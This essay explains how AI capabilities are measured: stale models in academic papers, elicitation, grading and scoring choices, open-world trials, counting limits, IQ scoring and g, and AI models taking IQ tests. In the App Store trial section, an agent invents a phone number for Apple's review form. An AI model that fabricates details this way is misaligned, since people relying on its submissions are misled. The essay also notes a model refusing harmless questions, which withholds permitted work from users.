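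Readers of academic research face a slower version of this problem, because researchers often publish results about models that better ones have already overtaken. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, first posted in May 2026 and revised in September) used a language model to identify 18,574 papers that tested language models on medicine, law, coding and other applied subjects. For each paper, it compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test, and measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

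The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place, because fewer than one in five of the papers whose full text was available gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead reduced the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay increased it to 14.84. In the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points. This figure doesn't rely on assumed dates, but authors who report dates may also choose models more carefully. The gap was positive under every assumption, and it grew by about 4 points a year in the main analysis.

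Many papers also omit information readers need to judge the elicitation. Of the papers that tested models with a reasoning mode and had readable full text, 21% disclosed whether it was on. Only 6% of those testing models that could use tools disclosed whether the models had any. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor found no clear difference between papers with negative and positive conclusions in how outdated the tested models were. They did not rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change with a newer model.

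Gringras and Salahshoor also cite an earlier METR experiment as showing that elicitation makes much more difference than the choice of model version. METR's original report (2024) makes a weaker claim. METR gave 195 tasks to several versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold. The raw model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on about 5% of them, and the version released in June 2023 succeeded on about 30%. METR put the gain at 26 percentage points and called it comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

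That gain came from OpenAI's further training, which outside evaluators usually cannot repeat. METR then tried to improve the agent with better prompts, more tools and a method that generated eight possible actions at each step and chose the most promising. These changes added only 8 points, which was not statistically significant. METR had spent just a day or two on prompting the raw model, so the 26-point estimate may be too high. It also had limited access for training the model further, so the 8-point estimate may be too low. In the Project Zero experiment, by contrast, a debugger and room to reason raised GPT-4 Turbo's score far more. Elicitation seems to add more when the original set-up lacked something the task required.

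### The grader

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct. The review did not include answers marked right, so it could not catch any that were wrong.

Graders agree less when the categories are vaguer. When Kelly and colleagues asked two models to sort the same failures, one classed 40% as near misses and the other 32%.

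Results depend on the scoring rules as well as the grader. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its attempts. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because the questions were harmless, and the model's consistency score was 63.0%. Counting refusals as successes would have raised it to 67.4%. Their choice makes sense for someone deciding whether to use the model, but an evaluator testing whether it can count objects would have reason to treat refusals separately.

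### Open-world evaluations

Some evaluators give up repeatability to find the best result a model can reach. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-world evaluations" for long, messy, realistic tasks that evaluators run only once or a few times and study in detail. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors).

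This approach aims to measure a model's best performance. Estimating an average takes many runs, but one genuine success is enough to show that a task is possible, so evaluators can spend their whole budget on a single serious attempt. An Anthropic researcher had agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, in an experiment that cost about $20,000. Few evaluators could afford to repeat that hundreds of times. Kapoor and colleagues hope that such attempts will give early warning of abilities that later become cheap and common.

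In their own first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the program, sign it, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through its review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention by a person, after it forgot where some login details were stored. It also invented a phone number for the review form, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown. The trial cost about $1,000, all but $25 of it spent on checking whether Apple had finished its review. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before they announced it, because agents may soon be able to submit apps in bulk.

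One success in one attempt gives a 95% lower limit of only 5% on the success rate, by the same reasoning that gave an upper limit after a run of failures. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such trials cannot rank models, because two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. Other teams also can't repeat the trial exactly, because Apple may change its procedures and a later agent may find an account of the first attempt online. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved alone. To reduce these problems, Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording every intervention, publishing the agent's logs and, where possible, reporting how often it succeeds for a given amount of money.

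### A breaking point in counting

On very narrow tasks, evaluators can locate a model's limit quite precisely. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas, and asked how many there were. They lengthened the row step by step and marked an answer right only if the count was exact.

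They define a model's counting capacity as the row length τ beyond which it usually fails to give the exact count. To find τ, they fit two success rates to all of the model's answers, one above a half for rows up to τ and one below a half for longer rows, and choose the τ that makes those answers most likely. They report a boundary only if two rates fit clearly better than one. A single early mistake does not count as the boundary. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the first wrong answer was an isolated mistake.

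The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy usually fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth of the capacity, so for a model that could count to 300, the drop would typically span about 30 items. When Dai and Fan repeated the measurement around the breaking point in nine models, each model's results had a standard deviation of 0.7% to 6% of its capacity. Repeat scans that began with short rows varied more, and a single scan could differ from the others by 20% to 30%.

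Even this boundary depends on the conditions. One model counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Dai and Fan tested eleven combinations of symbols on 16 models. Differences between the models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), the symbols accounted for 6%, and the rest came from noise and from symbols that suited some models better than others. Among six models with similar capacities, however, the models accounted for only 39% and the symbols for 30%. The choice of symbols is therefore unlikely to make a weak counter look strong, but it could easily reverse the order of two models with similar capacities.

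Extra reasoning did not help the typical model. In 77 comparisons of a model with and without reasoning, the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Some models gained or lost substantially. The models had no tools for counting. A program that read the row directly could easily count the items, but a model that first had to copy the row into the program might still fail, because the two models Dai and Fan tested on copying began to make errors after a few hundred items.

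Counting suits this method because each added item makes the task harder and every answer is clearly right or wrong. Finding software faults and giving medical advice have no single measure of difficulty like the number of items. Dai and Fan found that models with higher counting capacities also tended to have longer time horizons in METR's tests, even after allowing for general capability. That result covers only 24 models, and they found it by searching through 66 benchmarks. They do not claim that a model needs to count well to carry out long tasks.

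### Stating a theory of capability

Many of the errors in the counting test followed a pattern. Some models gave answers that were exactly 100 too low or too high, for example. Errors of this sort do not fit the classical assumption that a score is a true value plus random noise. Jo and Wilson therefore add terms for the systematic influences on a model's score φᵢ on question i:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

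Here θᵢ is the model's underlying success on the question, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the wording, r(h) is the effect of settings such as temperature, g(c) is the effect of the surrounding context, and εᵢ is the remaining noise. The dots stand for influences nobody has listed yet. Repeating a test shrinks only the average of εᵢ. To separate θᵢ from the effect of wording, evaluators must assume something about s, for instance that it averages to zero over all the natural ways of asking the question. Nobody can fully check this assumption, so Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state it.

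They also want evaluators to define capability, because the same answers can support different conclusions depending on the definition. In one theory, capability is average accuracy. In another, it is an ability that counts for more when the questions are harder. In a third, it is a set of separate skills, so the question "3 + 4 − 1" requires both addition and subtraction. A test-taker may still slip despite having both skills, or guess correctly despite lacking one.

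Jo and Wilson applied these theories to seven small open models on eight tasks. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks but received a higher ability estimate on the task with harder questions. Estimates of separate skills changed even more easily. When Jo and Wilson added "world knowledge" to their list of skills, the models' estimated social reasoning rose markedly even though their answers were the same, because some of their errors could now count as missing knowledge rather than poor social reasoning.

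Jo and Wilson propose that every evaluation should come with an Evaluation Card on which the evaluators state four things:

- what a higher score is supposed to mean
- whether the tasks draw on one ability or several
- which sources of variation the evaluators averaged over and which they held fixed
- whether the conclusions survive under another plausible theory

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist that overlaps with the third of these, covering details such as the exact model version, the tools and the reasoning mode. They estimate that its three core items would take about two sentences to report in a typical paper. A full Evaluation Card takes more work, since checking another theory may require extra data, such as estimates of how hard each question is.

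One objection is that developers don't need a theory to use benchmarks as quick engineering checks of whether today's version beats yesterday's. Jo and Wilson accept this use but reply that people later quote the same scores as evidence of general progress or safety, where the unstated assumptions matter. Another objection is that a benchmark should be judged by how well it predicts real-world results, whatever it is supposed to measure. Jo and Wilson agree that real-world performance is the final test, but they think a stated theory makes it clearer what a score does and does not predict.

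## How an IQ score is made and what it assumes

Jo and Wilson want evaluators to say what a higher score is supposed to mean. Psychologists have argued about the meaning of IQ for more than a century, but they largely agree on how to produce the score. They give a person many short tasks, compare the results with those of other people the same age, and express the person's rank on a scale with an average of 100.

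"IQ" stands for intelligence quotient. Early testers divided a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who could do what most eight-year-olds could do had an IQ of 133. Modern scores are still called IQs, but they are no longer calculated by this division.

### From raw answers to a score

The most widely used IQ test for adults is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, or WAIS. Its fifth edition, published in 2024, has 20 groups of tasks called subtests. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* describes the five areas they cover: solving problems with words, solving visual puzzles, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, holding information in mind while using it, and working quickly with easy material. The overall IQ comes from seven of the subtests, which take about 45 minutes.

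Choosing the tasks involves judgement. The previous edition used ten subtests for the overall score, and the current one uses seven. The publisher, Pearson, explains in *Test framework, revision goals, and general practice issues* that it chose these seven partly because they predict other outcomes better and are more closely related to general intelligence. Pearson also wanted to keep differences between racial and ethnic groups as small as possible.

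The publisher then gives the test to a norm sample, the group of people whose scores determine what counts as average or high. Pearson's *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025) reports a sample of 2,020 people. Pearson tested them in 2023 and 2024 and matched the sample to the census on five demographic variables.

Next, the publisher converts raw scores into ranks. *Reliability and validity of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based neuropsychological assessment* explains the method, which the Wechsler tests also use. Within each age group, the scorers work out what share of people fall below each raw score. They then find the point on a standard bell curve that has the same share of the curve below it. This point, z, is a number of standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) above or below the average. The IQ score is

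IQ = 100 + 15z

Suppose a 30-year-old does better than 99.2% of her age group. On a standard bell curve, 99.2% of the area lies below z = 2.4, so her IQ is 100 + 15 × 2.4 = 136. The table shows other scores and how many people would score above each one in a group the size of the WAIS norm sample.

| Share of people below | z | IQ | Expected number above, out of 2,020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | −1 | 85 | 1,700 |
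| 50% | 0 | 100 | 1,010 |
| 84% | 1 | 115 | 320 |
| 97.7% | 2 | 130 | 46 |
| 99.2% | 2.4 | 136 | 17 |
| 99.997% | 4 | 160 | 0.06 |

An IQ of 160 should occur in about one person in 32,000, so a sample of 2,020 will usually contain nobody that far from the average. Any score that extreme depends on an assumption about how scores are distributed beyond the range of the people the publisher tested.

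The bell curve of IQ scores comes from the scoring method. *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, distinguishes two ways of converting raw scores. The first subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which keeps the shape of the raw distribution. The second converts ranks to points on a bell curve, which produces a bell curve whatever shape the raw scores had. The shape of the IQ distribution is therefore not evidence that intelligence is distributed that way.

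Norms also go out of date. In *To g or Not to g?*, a study of children aged 7 to 15, scores rose by about three IQ points per decade of birth and fell when a newly normed version of the test came into use. At that rate, answers that score 100 against norms set 20 years ago would score about 94 against new ones.

### Spearman's correlations

Adding up scores on such different tasks would make little sense if people who did well on one did no better than average on the others. The British psychologist Charles Spearman investigated this in *General Intelligence* (1904). He collected boys' examination results at an English preparatory school, obtained a ranking of their musical ability, and tested how small a difference in pitch they could hear. He then calculated the correlation between each pair of measures. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise together perfectly and 0 when they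 have no straight-line relationship.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive. Oddly, musical ability went together more closely with Latin and Greek than with hearing differences in pitch.

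Spearman explained the pattern by a common function that enters into all these activities to different degrees. If a is the correlation between an activity and the common function, then two activities i and j should correlate at

r = aᵢ × aⱼ

This can be tested on any four activities. Multiplying the Classics–pitch correlation by the English–music one gives 0.66 × 0.51 = 0.337, and multiplying the Classics–music correlation by the English–pitch one gives 0.63 × 0.54 = 0.340. Both products contain the same four a's, so they should be equal, and they nearly are. Other sets of four fit less well. With Classics, French, mathematics and pitch, one pairing gives 0.37 and another 0.46.

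Spearman's main result on pitch came from only 22 boys. He also tried to correct his correlations for measurement error, but one corrected value was 1.04, above the maximum possible correlation of 1. He said his law needed far more evidence. Psychologists have since regularly found positive correlations across cognitive tests, a pattern they call the positive manifold. They call the single dimension behind it the general factor, or g. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021), g typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance (the squared spread of scores) in intelligence tests.

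### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved quantities that could produce a table of correlations. For example, suppose a large group takes five tests and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Rescaling each test's scores to have a variance of 1 makes the total variance 5.

Now look for the weighted sum of the five scores that captures as much of this variance as possible, on condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Since the tests are interchangeable, the best weights are all equal, at 1/√5. The variance of the sum is then a fifth of all the entries in the correlation table, which has five 1s (each test with itself) and twenty 0.5s:

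(5 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) / 5 = 3

This sum, called the first principal component, therefore captures 3 of the 5 units, or 60%. Four other dimensions split the remaining 2 units evenly, each capturing 10% of the total. If the tests were unrelated, the first component would capture only 20%.

This component includes some variation that belongs to the individual tests. In Spearman's model, each test would correlate with the common factor at √0.5, or about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 gives the observed correlation of 0.5 between any two tests. The factor then accounts for half the variance of each test but 83% of the variance of the five-test total, since the parts peculiar to each test partly cancel out when added together. This is the main statistical reason for using varied tasks instead of one long test of, say, vocabulary.

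### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

Real correlations are less even than in this example. Two verbal tests usually have more in common with each other than with a spatial puzzle, so psychologists also look for factors that only some tests share. The best-known result is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) hierarchy, which has three levels. The top level is g. The second consists of broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving new problems), comprehension-knowledge (what is learned from education and culture), working memory and processing speed. The third consists of narrow abilities such as deduction or knowledge of word meanings. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* reports about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, while *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* reports 17 broad ones.

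Horn and Carroll agreed less than the shared name suggests. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts that the test author Richard Woodcock proposed the name to them in 1999 as a convenience for people developing two commercial tests. Horn thought g was a statistical abstraction that did not correspond to any ability in the brain. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological but accepted that this was unproven.

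Critics have also called the theory circular, because some test designers built their tests around it and then used the results to support it. McGrew, who worked on those tests, accepts this criticism for the early years but says later researchers have found support for the theory in other tests. He cites an analysis of six test batteries in which the CHC classification held for 65 of 66 subtests.

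### Repeatability and prediction

People can use a score without agreeing on what causes it, as long as it is stable and predicts something. IQ scores are quite stable. The standard error of a modern test can be as low as three points, so a person who scores 136 would usually fall between about 130 and 142 on that test. In one long-running study, children's average scores at ages five to seven correlated at 0.86 with their average scores at 17 and 18. Scores vary more between different tests. In the norming study for the KABC-II, a children's test, one pupil scored 90 on it, and 95 and 111 on two others.

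Conway and colleagues list academic achievement, job performance, income, health and length of life among the outcomes that g helps to predict. These predictions are about averages. Suppose IQ correlates at 0.5 with performance in some job, and both follow bell curves. People with an IQ of 130, which is two standard deviations above the mean, would on average perform one standard deviation above the mean in the job. But their individual results would vary a great deal, and about one in eight would do worse than the average worker.

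### What g might be

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". He meant this as a starting point, though people often quote it as a joke about psychologists. He thought the everyday word "intelligence" was much too broad, and wanted to use the narrow definition only until further observation justified extending it.

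A century later, psychologists still disagree about how far to extend it. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares two views of a general factor, or g. It might be like temperature, which causes the readings on a set of cheap thermometers to rise and fall together, or like an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing without causing any of them to succeed. On the first view, g is a latent trait, a property that testers infer from people's answers rather than observe directly.

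Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman, showed in 1916 that g need not be a single ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If every test uses a random half of the bonds, each test shares half of its bonds with any other test, and the two correlate at 0.5. Five such tests produce the same table as in the worked example, and the first component again accounts for 60% of the variance, even though a bond is used in all five tests only by chance.

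Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, objects that Thomson assumed the general intelligence he claimed to have explained away. The bonds have to be useful for every kind of problem, so in Tredoux's view they are general intelligence divided into small pieces. Thomson also never said what a bond was.

Conway and Kovacs have tried to fill that gap with process overlap theory. It replaces the bonds with psychological processes, some of which serve only one area, such as spatial reasoning, while others control attention and are needed in many areas. No single process is needed for every question. Strength in one area cannot make up for failure in another, so someone with excellent spatial skills will still get a puzzle wrong if their attention fails. Attention therefore limits performance on many different tests, which makes the scores correlate. Conway and colleagues acknowledge that they have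 not yet established which attention processes are involved.

In the mutualism model, which van der Maas helped develop, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. If xᵢ is the level of one ability, it grows at the rate

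dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

where aᵢ sets the speed of growth, Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from ability j. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Suppose there are five abilities whose K's are unrelated and equally variable, and each point of one ability adds 0.13 points to every other. The finished abilities then all correlate at about 0.5, as in the worked example's table. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same correlations. Factor analysis of a single set of scores therefore cannot distinguish the two models. Researchers who apply it to AI models' benchmark results face the same difficulty.

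Following people over time can help test these explanations. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who began with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this pattern, and a mutualism model fitted the changes better than one based on g. But the study covered only two abilities, at ages when much of cognitive development is over. The explanations are also compatible, and van der Maas and colleagues think all of them may be partly right.

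Even a very stable general factor may reveal little about an individual mind. In *Beyond Structure and Change*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026) followed several groups of Greek-speaking children. In a group tested three times between the ages of 6 and 13, the pattern of correlations hardly changed, but the children who improved across the board in one year were not the ones who did so in the next. The general factor described differences between the children much better than it described any one child's development.

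### What has to be true of the test-taker

A score calculated with the formula 100 + 15z has its usual meaning as an IQ only if the person belongs to the population that the norm sample represents. For intelligence tests, this is typically people of the same age in the same country, according to *Bayesian Gaussian distributional regression models for more efficient norm estimation*. For example, the formula can be used to compare an adult with ten-year-olds, but the result would not be an IQ.

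The questions must also be new to the test-taker. People in the norm sample had to work out the answers, so a person who has memorised them gets a high rank for a different skill. Practising similar questions can have a similar but milder effect, and van der Maas and colleagues warn that training can seriously bias the measurement of intelligence.

Testers also assume that people make a real effort. Spearman once had to arrange tests of judging brightness and weight at a few hours' notice, and the schoolmasters left the room after the first few minutes. Some boys were very keen and others "visibly indifferent", and he decided the results were not seriously usable. In a group test at a village school, he offered a small prize for attention but still had to take "energetic measures" against copying.

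Finally, everyone has to take the test under comparable conditions, with comparable instructions, task order and time limits. Pearson tells examiners not to skip the simple task of repeating digits in the order they are heard, because some people who skip it do worse on the harder digit tasks that follow, perhaps after missing a step in the instructions. AI evaluators would recognise this as an elicitation effect. Human testers deal with it by giving everyone the same introduction. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show the best each person could do.

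### Ranks and limits

An IQ score compares a person with other people, but some tests measure a person against a fixed standard instead. *Continuous norming of psychometric tests* gives the example of a reading test in which a child has to read a text aloud within a certain time and with no more than a set number of errors. Passing shows that the child can do that task under those conditions, regardless of how other children did. This kind of test is closer to what evaluators want when they look for a model's capability boundary.

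An IQ of 85 means that about 84% of people of the same age scored higher. It does not show which problems the person cannot solve. Two people can also reach the same total with different strengths. One may have a large vocabulary and work slowly and carefully, while the other has a smaller vocabulary but works faster. The WAIS therefore reports separate scores for its five areas alongside the overall IQ.

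A wrong answer on an IQ test may not show the limit of what a person can do. The designers set time limits to bring out differences between people, rather than to find out what each could do with unlimited time. Some of the WAIS puzzles have strict limits because, as Pearson explains, people of lower ability can eventually solve them if they have long enough. On another subtest, which asks people to complete visual patterns, extra time did not generally help those who were struggling, so examiners may allow more of it to someone who has been answering slowly but correctly.

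Boring mentions competent surgeons, of undoubted value to the US Army, who scored low on its intelligence tests during the First World War. He thought the scores meant only that they had taken relatively long to acquire their skill. An examiner who took a low score to show what the surgeons could not do would have wrongly stopped them from operating.

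## What happens when models take intelligence tests

Computer programs were scoring above the human average on some IQ tests long before language models existed. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes one that began as a third-year undergraduate project and took about a quarter of a semester. The paper was a reply to the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who in 2011 had challenged AI researchers to put their programs through real IQ tests. Detterman had in mind IBM's Watson, which had just won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and he doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. But Sanghi and Dowe had already published such a result in 2003.

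### A 960-line program

The program consisted of about 960 lines of Perl code and a list of 25,143 words. Sanghi and Dowe had noticed that most IQ questions come in a few formats, and the program had rules for two of them.

In the first format, the test-taker fills in a missing letter or number in a series. The program checked each series against a short list of patterns, such as adding the same number each time (7, 10, 13, 16), multiplying by the same number (3, 6, 12, 24), and listing squares or cubes. It also tried mixtures of patterns. In the series 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, for example, each number is the sum of the two before it plus 2, so the next is 32. In the second format, the test-taker finds a fragment that completes two or more words, such as "sun" for "-light" and "-flower". For these questions, the program used its word list.

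For every other format, Sanghi and Dowe gave the program the expected score for random guessing. It still scored above 100 on some tests, including tests it had not seen.

People who do well on one task tend to do well on others, so a few question formats can indicate many of a person's abilities. The Perl program could complete series and words but do nothing else. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that psychologists had spent a century refining IQ tests for people, and that the tests relied on too many assumptions to work on machines.

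Test designers could respond by dropping the formats that programs can handle. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compared the result to a CAPTCHA. Such a test would separate people from the machines of the day, which is not the same as measuring intelligence, and the designers would have to rewrite it every year or so. Better-defined questions did not solve the problem either. In 1998 Hernández-Orallo helped to design the C-test, a set of series questions whose difficulty was defined mathematically, as roughly the length of the shortest program that could generate the series. People's scores on it correlated strongly with their IQ scores, but the Perl program could do slightly better than people.

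The Perl program shows that a good IQ score can come from a very narrow ability, so claiming a broad one requires other evidence. It doesn't show that a language model's score is meaningless, because nobody writes rules into a language model for particular question formats, and it can do a great many other things.

### The Wechsler test as a set of prompts

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave ten models the WAIS-IV, the fourth edition of the Wechsler test. They turned each question into a prompt using the instructions in the examiner's manual, and two clinical psychologists scored the answers. Models have no age, so they chose to compare them with the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

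The models took subtests in three areas:

- **Verbal comprehension:** saying how two words are alike, defining words, answering general-knowledge questions and reasoning about everyday situations.
- **Working memory:** repeating digits forwards, backwards and in numerical order, doing mental arithmetic, and sorting mixed letters and numbers.
- **Perceptual reasoning:** completing a visual pattern, choosing the pieces that make up a shape, balancing a drawn set of scales, and saying what is missing from a picture.

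Galatzer-Levy and colleagues left out Block Design, in which people copy a pattern with real cubes. They also left out all the processing-speed subtests because they saw no way to follow the standard procedure. No model received an overall IQ, because calculating it requires a processing-speed score.

Turning the test into prompts made it easier in one way and harder in another. A person hears a string of digits once and has to remember it, whereas a model could refer back to the digits in its prompt while it answered. But the prompts kept phrases such as "Listen", and some models replied that they were listening, or that they could not hear, instead of repeating the digits.

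The table gives the scores of the six models that could accept pictures. The human average in each area is 100.

| Model | Verbal | Working memory | Visual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 52 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

GPT-4 Turbo's visual score was 86 points below its verbal score. Only about 0.2% of people in the norm sample had a comparable gap. A plain average of its three scores is 112, a little above most people's, even though one of the three was near the top of the human range and another was near the bottom.

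All six models scored near the bottom at spotting what was missing from a picture, such as a woman's shadow when the sign beside her casts one. Other visual skills were already improving. Claude 3 Opus scored at or near the bottom on patterns and on the drawn scales, but its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better than 25% of people on patterns and 50% on the drawn scales.

### Longer tests for newer models

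These models are now very old. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues published a follow-up, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, in May 2026. Its Wechsler scores are the same as those from 2024, except that the visual scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus are swapped. It adds the AIQ Benchmark, which has 428 questions in nine subtests. Most of the subtests are modelled on Wechsler's but go up to much harder questions. The AIQ's digit strings, for example, are up to 1,600 digits long, compared with nine in Wechsler's. The model only has to pick the correct string from four options, rather than write it out.

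Six generations of Google's Gemini took the AIQ. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of them on seven of the subtests.

| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Digits in the same order | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| Digits in reverse order | 39 | 89 | 100 |
| Balancing scales, in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
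| Balancing scales, in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing visual patterns | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of the scales task, because both use the same kind of equations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 20 percentage points higher when it received the problem in words. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suggest, based on gaps like this, that models have a built-in bias towards language, which more data and computing may not overcome. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in their table, scored the same on both versions.

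They also describe models' ability to organise what they see as "largely stagnant". The score for finding what is missing rose from 53% to 80%, mostly after Gemini 2.5 Pro. That subtest has only 49 questions, so the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. The safer reading is that visual tasks were still the weakest area in early 2026 and that the gap was closing fast.

### A public quiz and a private one

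The best-known IQ scores for AI models come from Tracking AI, a website where Maxim Lott publishes models' answers to an IQ test. The test comes from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, and has 35 puzzles. In each puzzle, the test-taker chooses the shape that completes a grid.

Lott reports in *AIs ranked by IQ* that ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a puzzle but still got it wrong because it had misread the picture. So in March 2024 he described every puzzle in words, precisely enough that a clever blind person could have drawn it. ChatGPT-4 then averaged 13 correct answers, which corresponds to an IQ of 85. Later that year OpenAI's o1 got 25 right, which The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reported as better than nine people in ten. The descriptions separate errors in reasoning from errors in reading the picture, but they also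 make it a different test, because the scale for converting scores into IQs is for the version people take by looking at pictures.

The Mensa quiz is public, so its questions and answers may be in models' training data. Evaluators call this contamination. To guard against it, Lott wrote a second set of questions and kept it off the internet. According to *AI took a huge leap in IQ*, he designed it to be as difficult as the Mensa quiz. In 2025 CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported these scores on the two sets:

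| Model | Public quiz | Offline set | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro (text) | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| o1 Pro (pictures) | 86 | 97 | −11 |

Even a small amount of contamination would produce a gap like o3's. ChatGPT-4 answered 13 questions correctly and scored an IQ of 85, while o1 answered 25 correctly and scored about 119, a difference of nearly three points per answer. At that rate, memorising seven answers would raise a model's score by about 20 points.

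The offline set may also be harder. CryptoSlate notes that Tracking AI has not explained how it converts answers into IQs. Tracking AI also gave no margins of error for its scores, each an average of seven runs. The picture-reading version of o1 Pro scored 11 points higher offline, which neither contamination nor a harder set would explain. Giving both sets to the same few hundred people could settle the question. If their average scores on the two sets matched and the models' did not, contamination would be a much stronger explanation.

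Keeping the questions private also doesn't remove every advantage. A model that has seen thousands of similar puzzles may have learned the usual tricks without having seen any of Lott's puzzles, much as people improve with practice. And anyone who tests a commercial model has to send the questions to the company that runs it.

According to *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline set in July 2026, the first models to score above 130. Versions that read the puzzles as pictures did equally well, so Lott's verbal descriptions no longer gave models an advantage. Claude Fable 5 scored 130, and Claude Opus 4.8 and a third version of GPT-5.6 scored between about 117 and 123.

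GPT-5.6 scored the same on private questions as o3 had on public ones in 2025. Memorised answers can't explain the rise on private questions unless Lott's questions leaked. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) had already found a steep upward trend across the public and offline tests.

Models have continued to score higher on the public quiz than on the offline set. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported a public score of 150 for GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026, when no model had passed 130 offline. If Tracking AI also gave that model the offline set, its score there was at least 20 points lower. Anyone who quotes an IQ from Tracking AI should therefore say which set it comes from.

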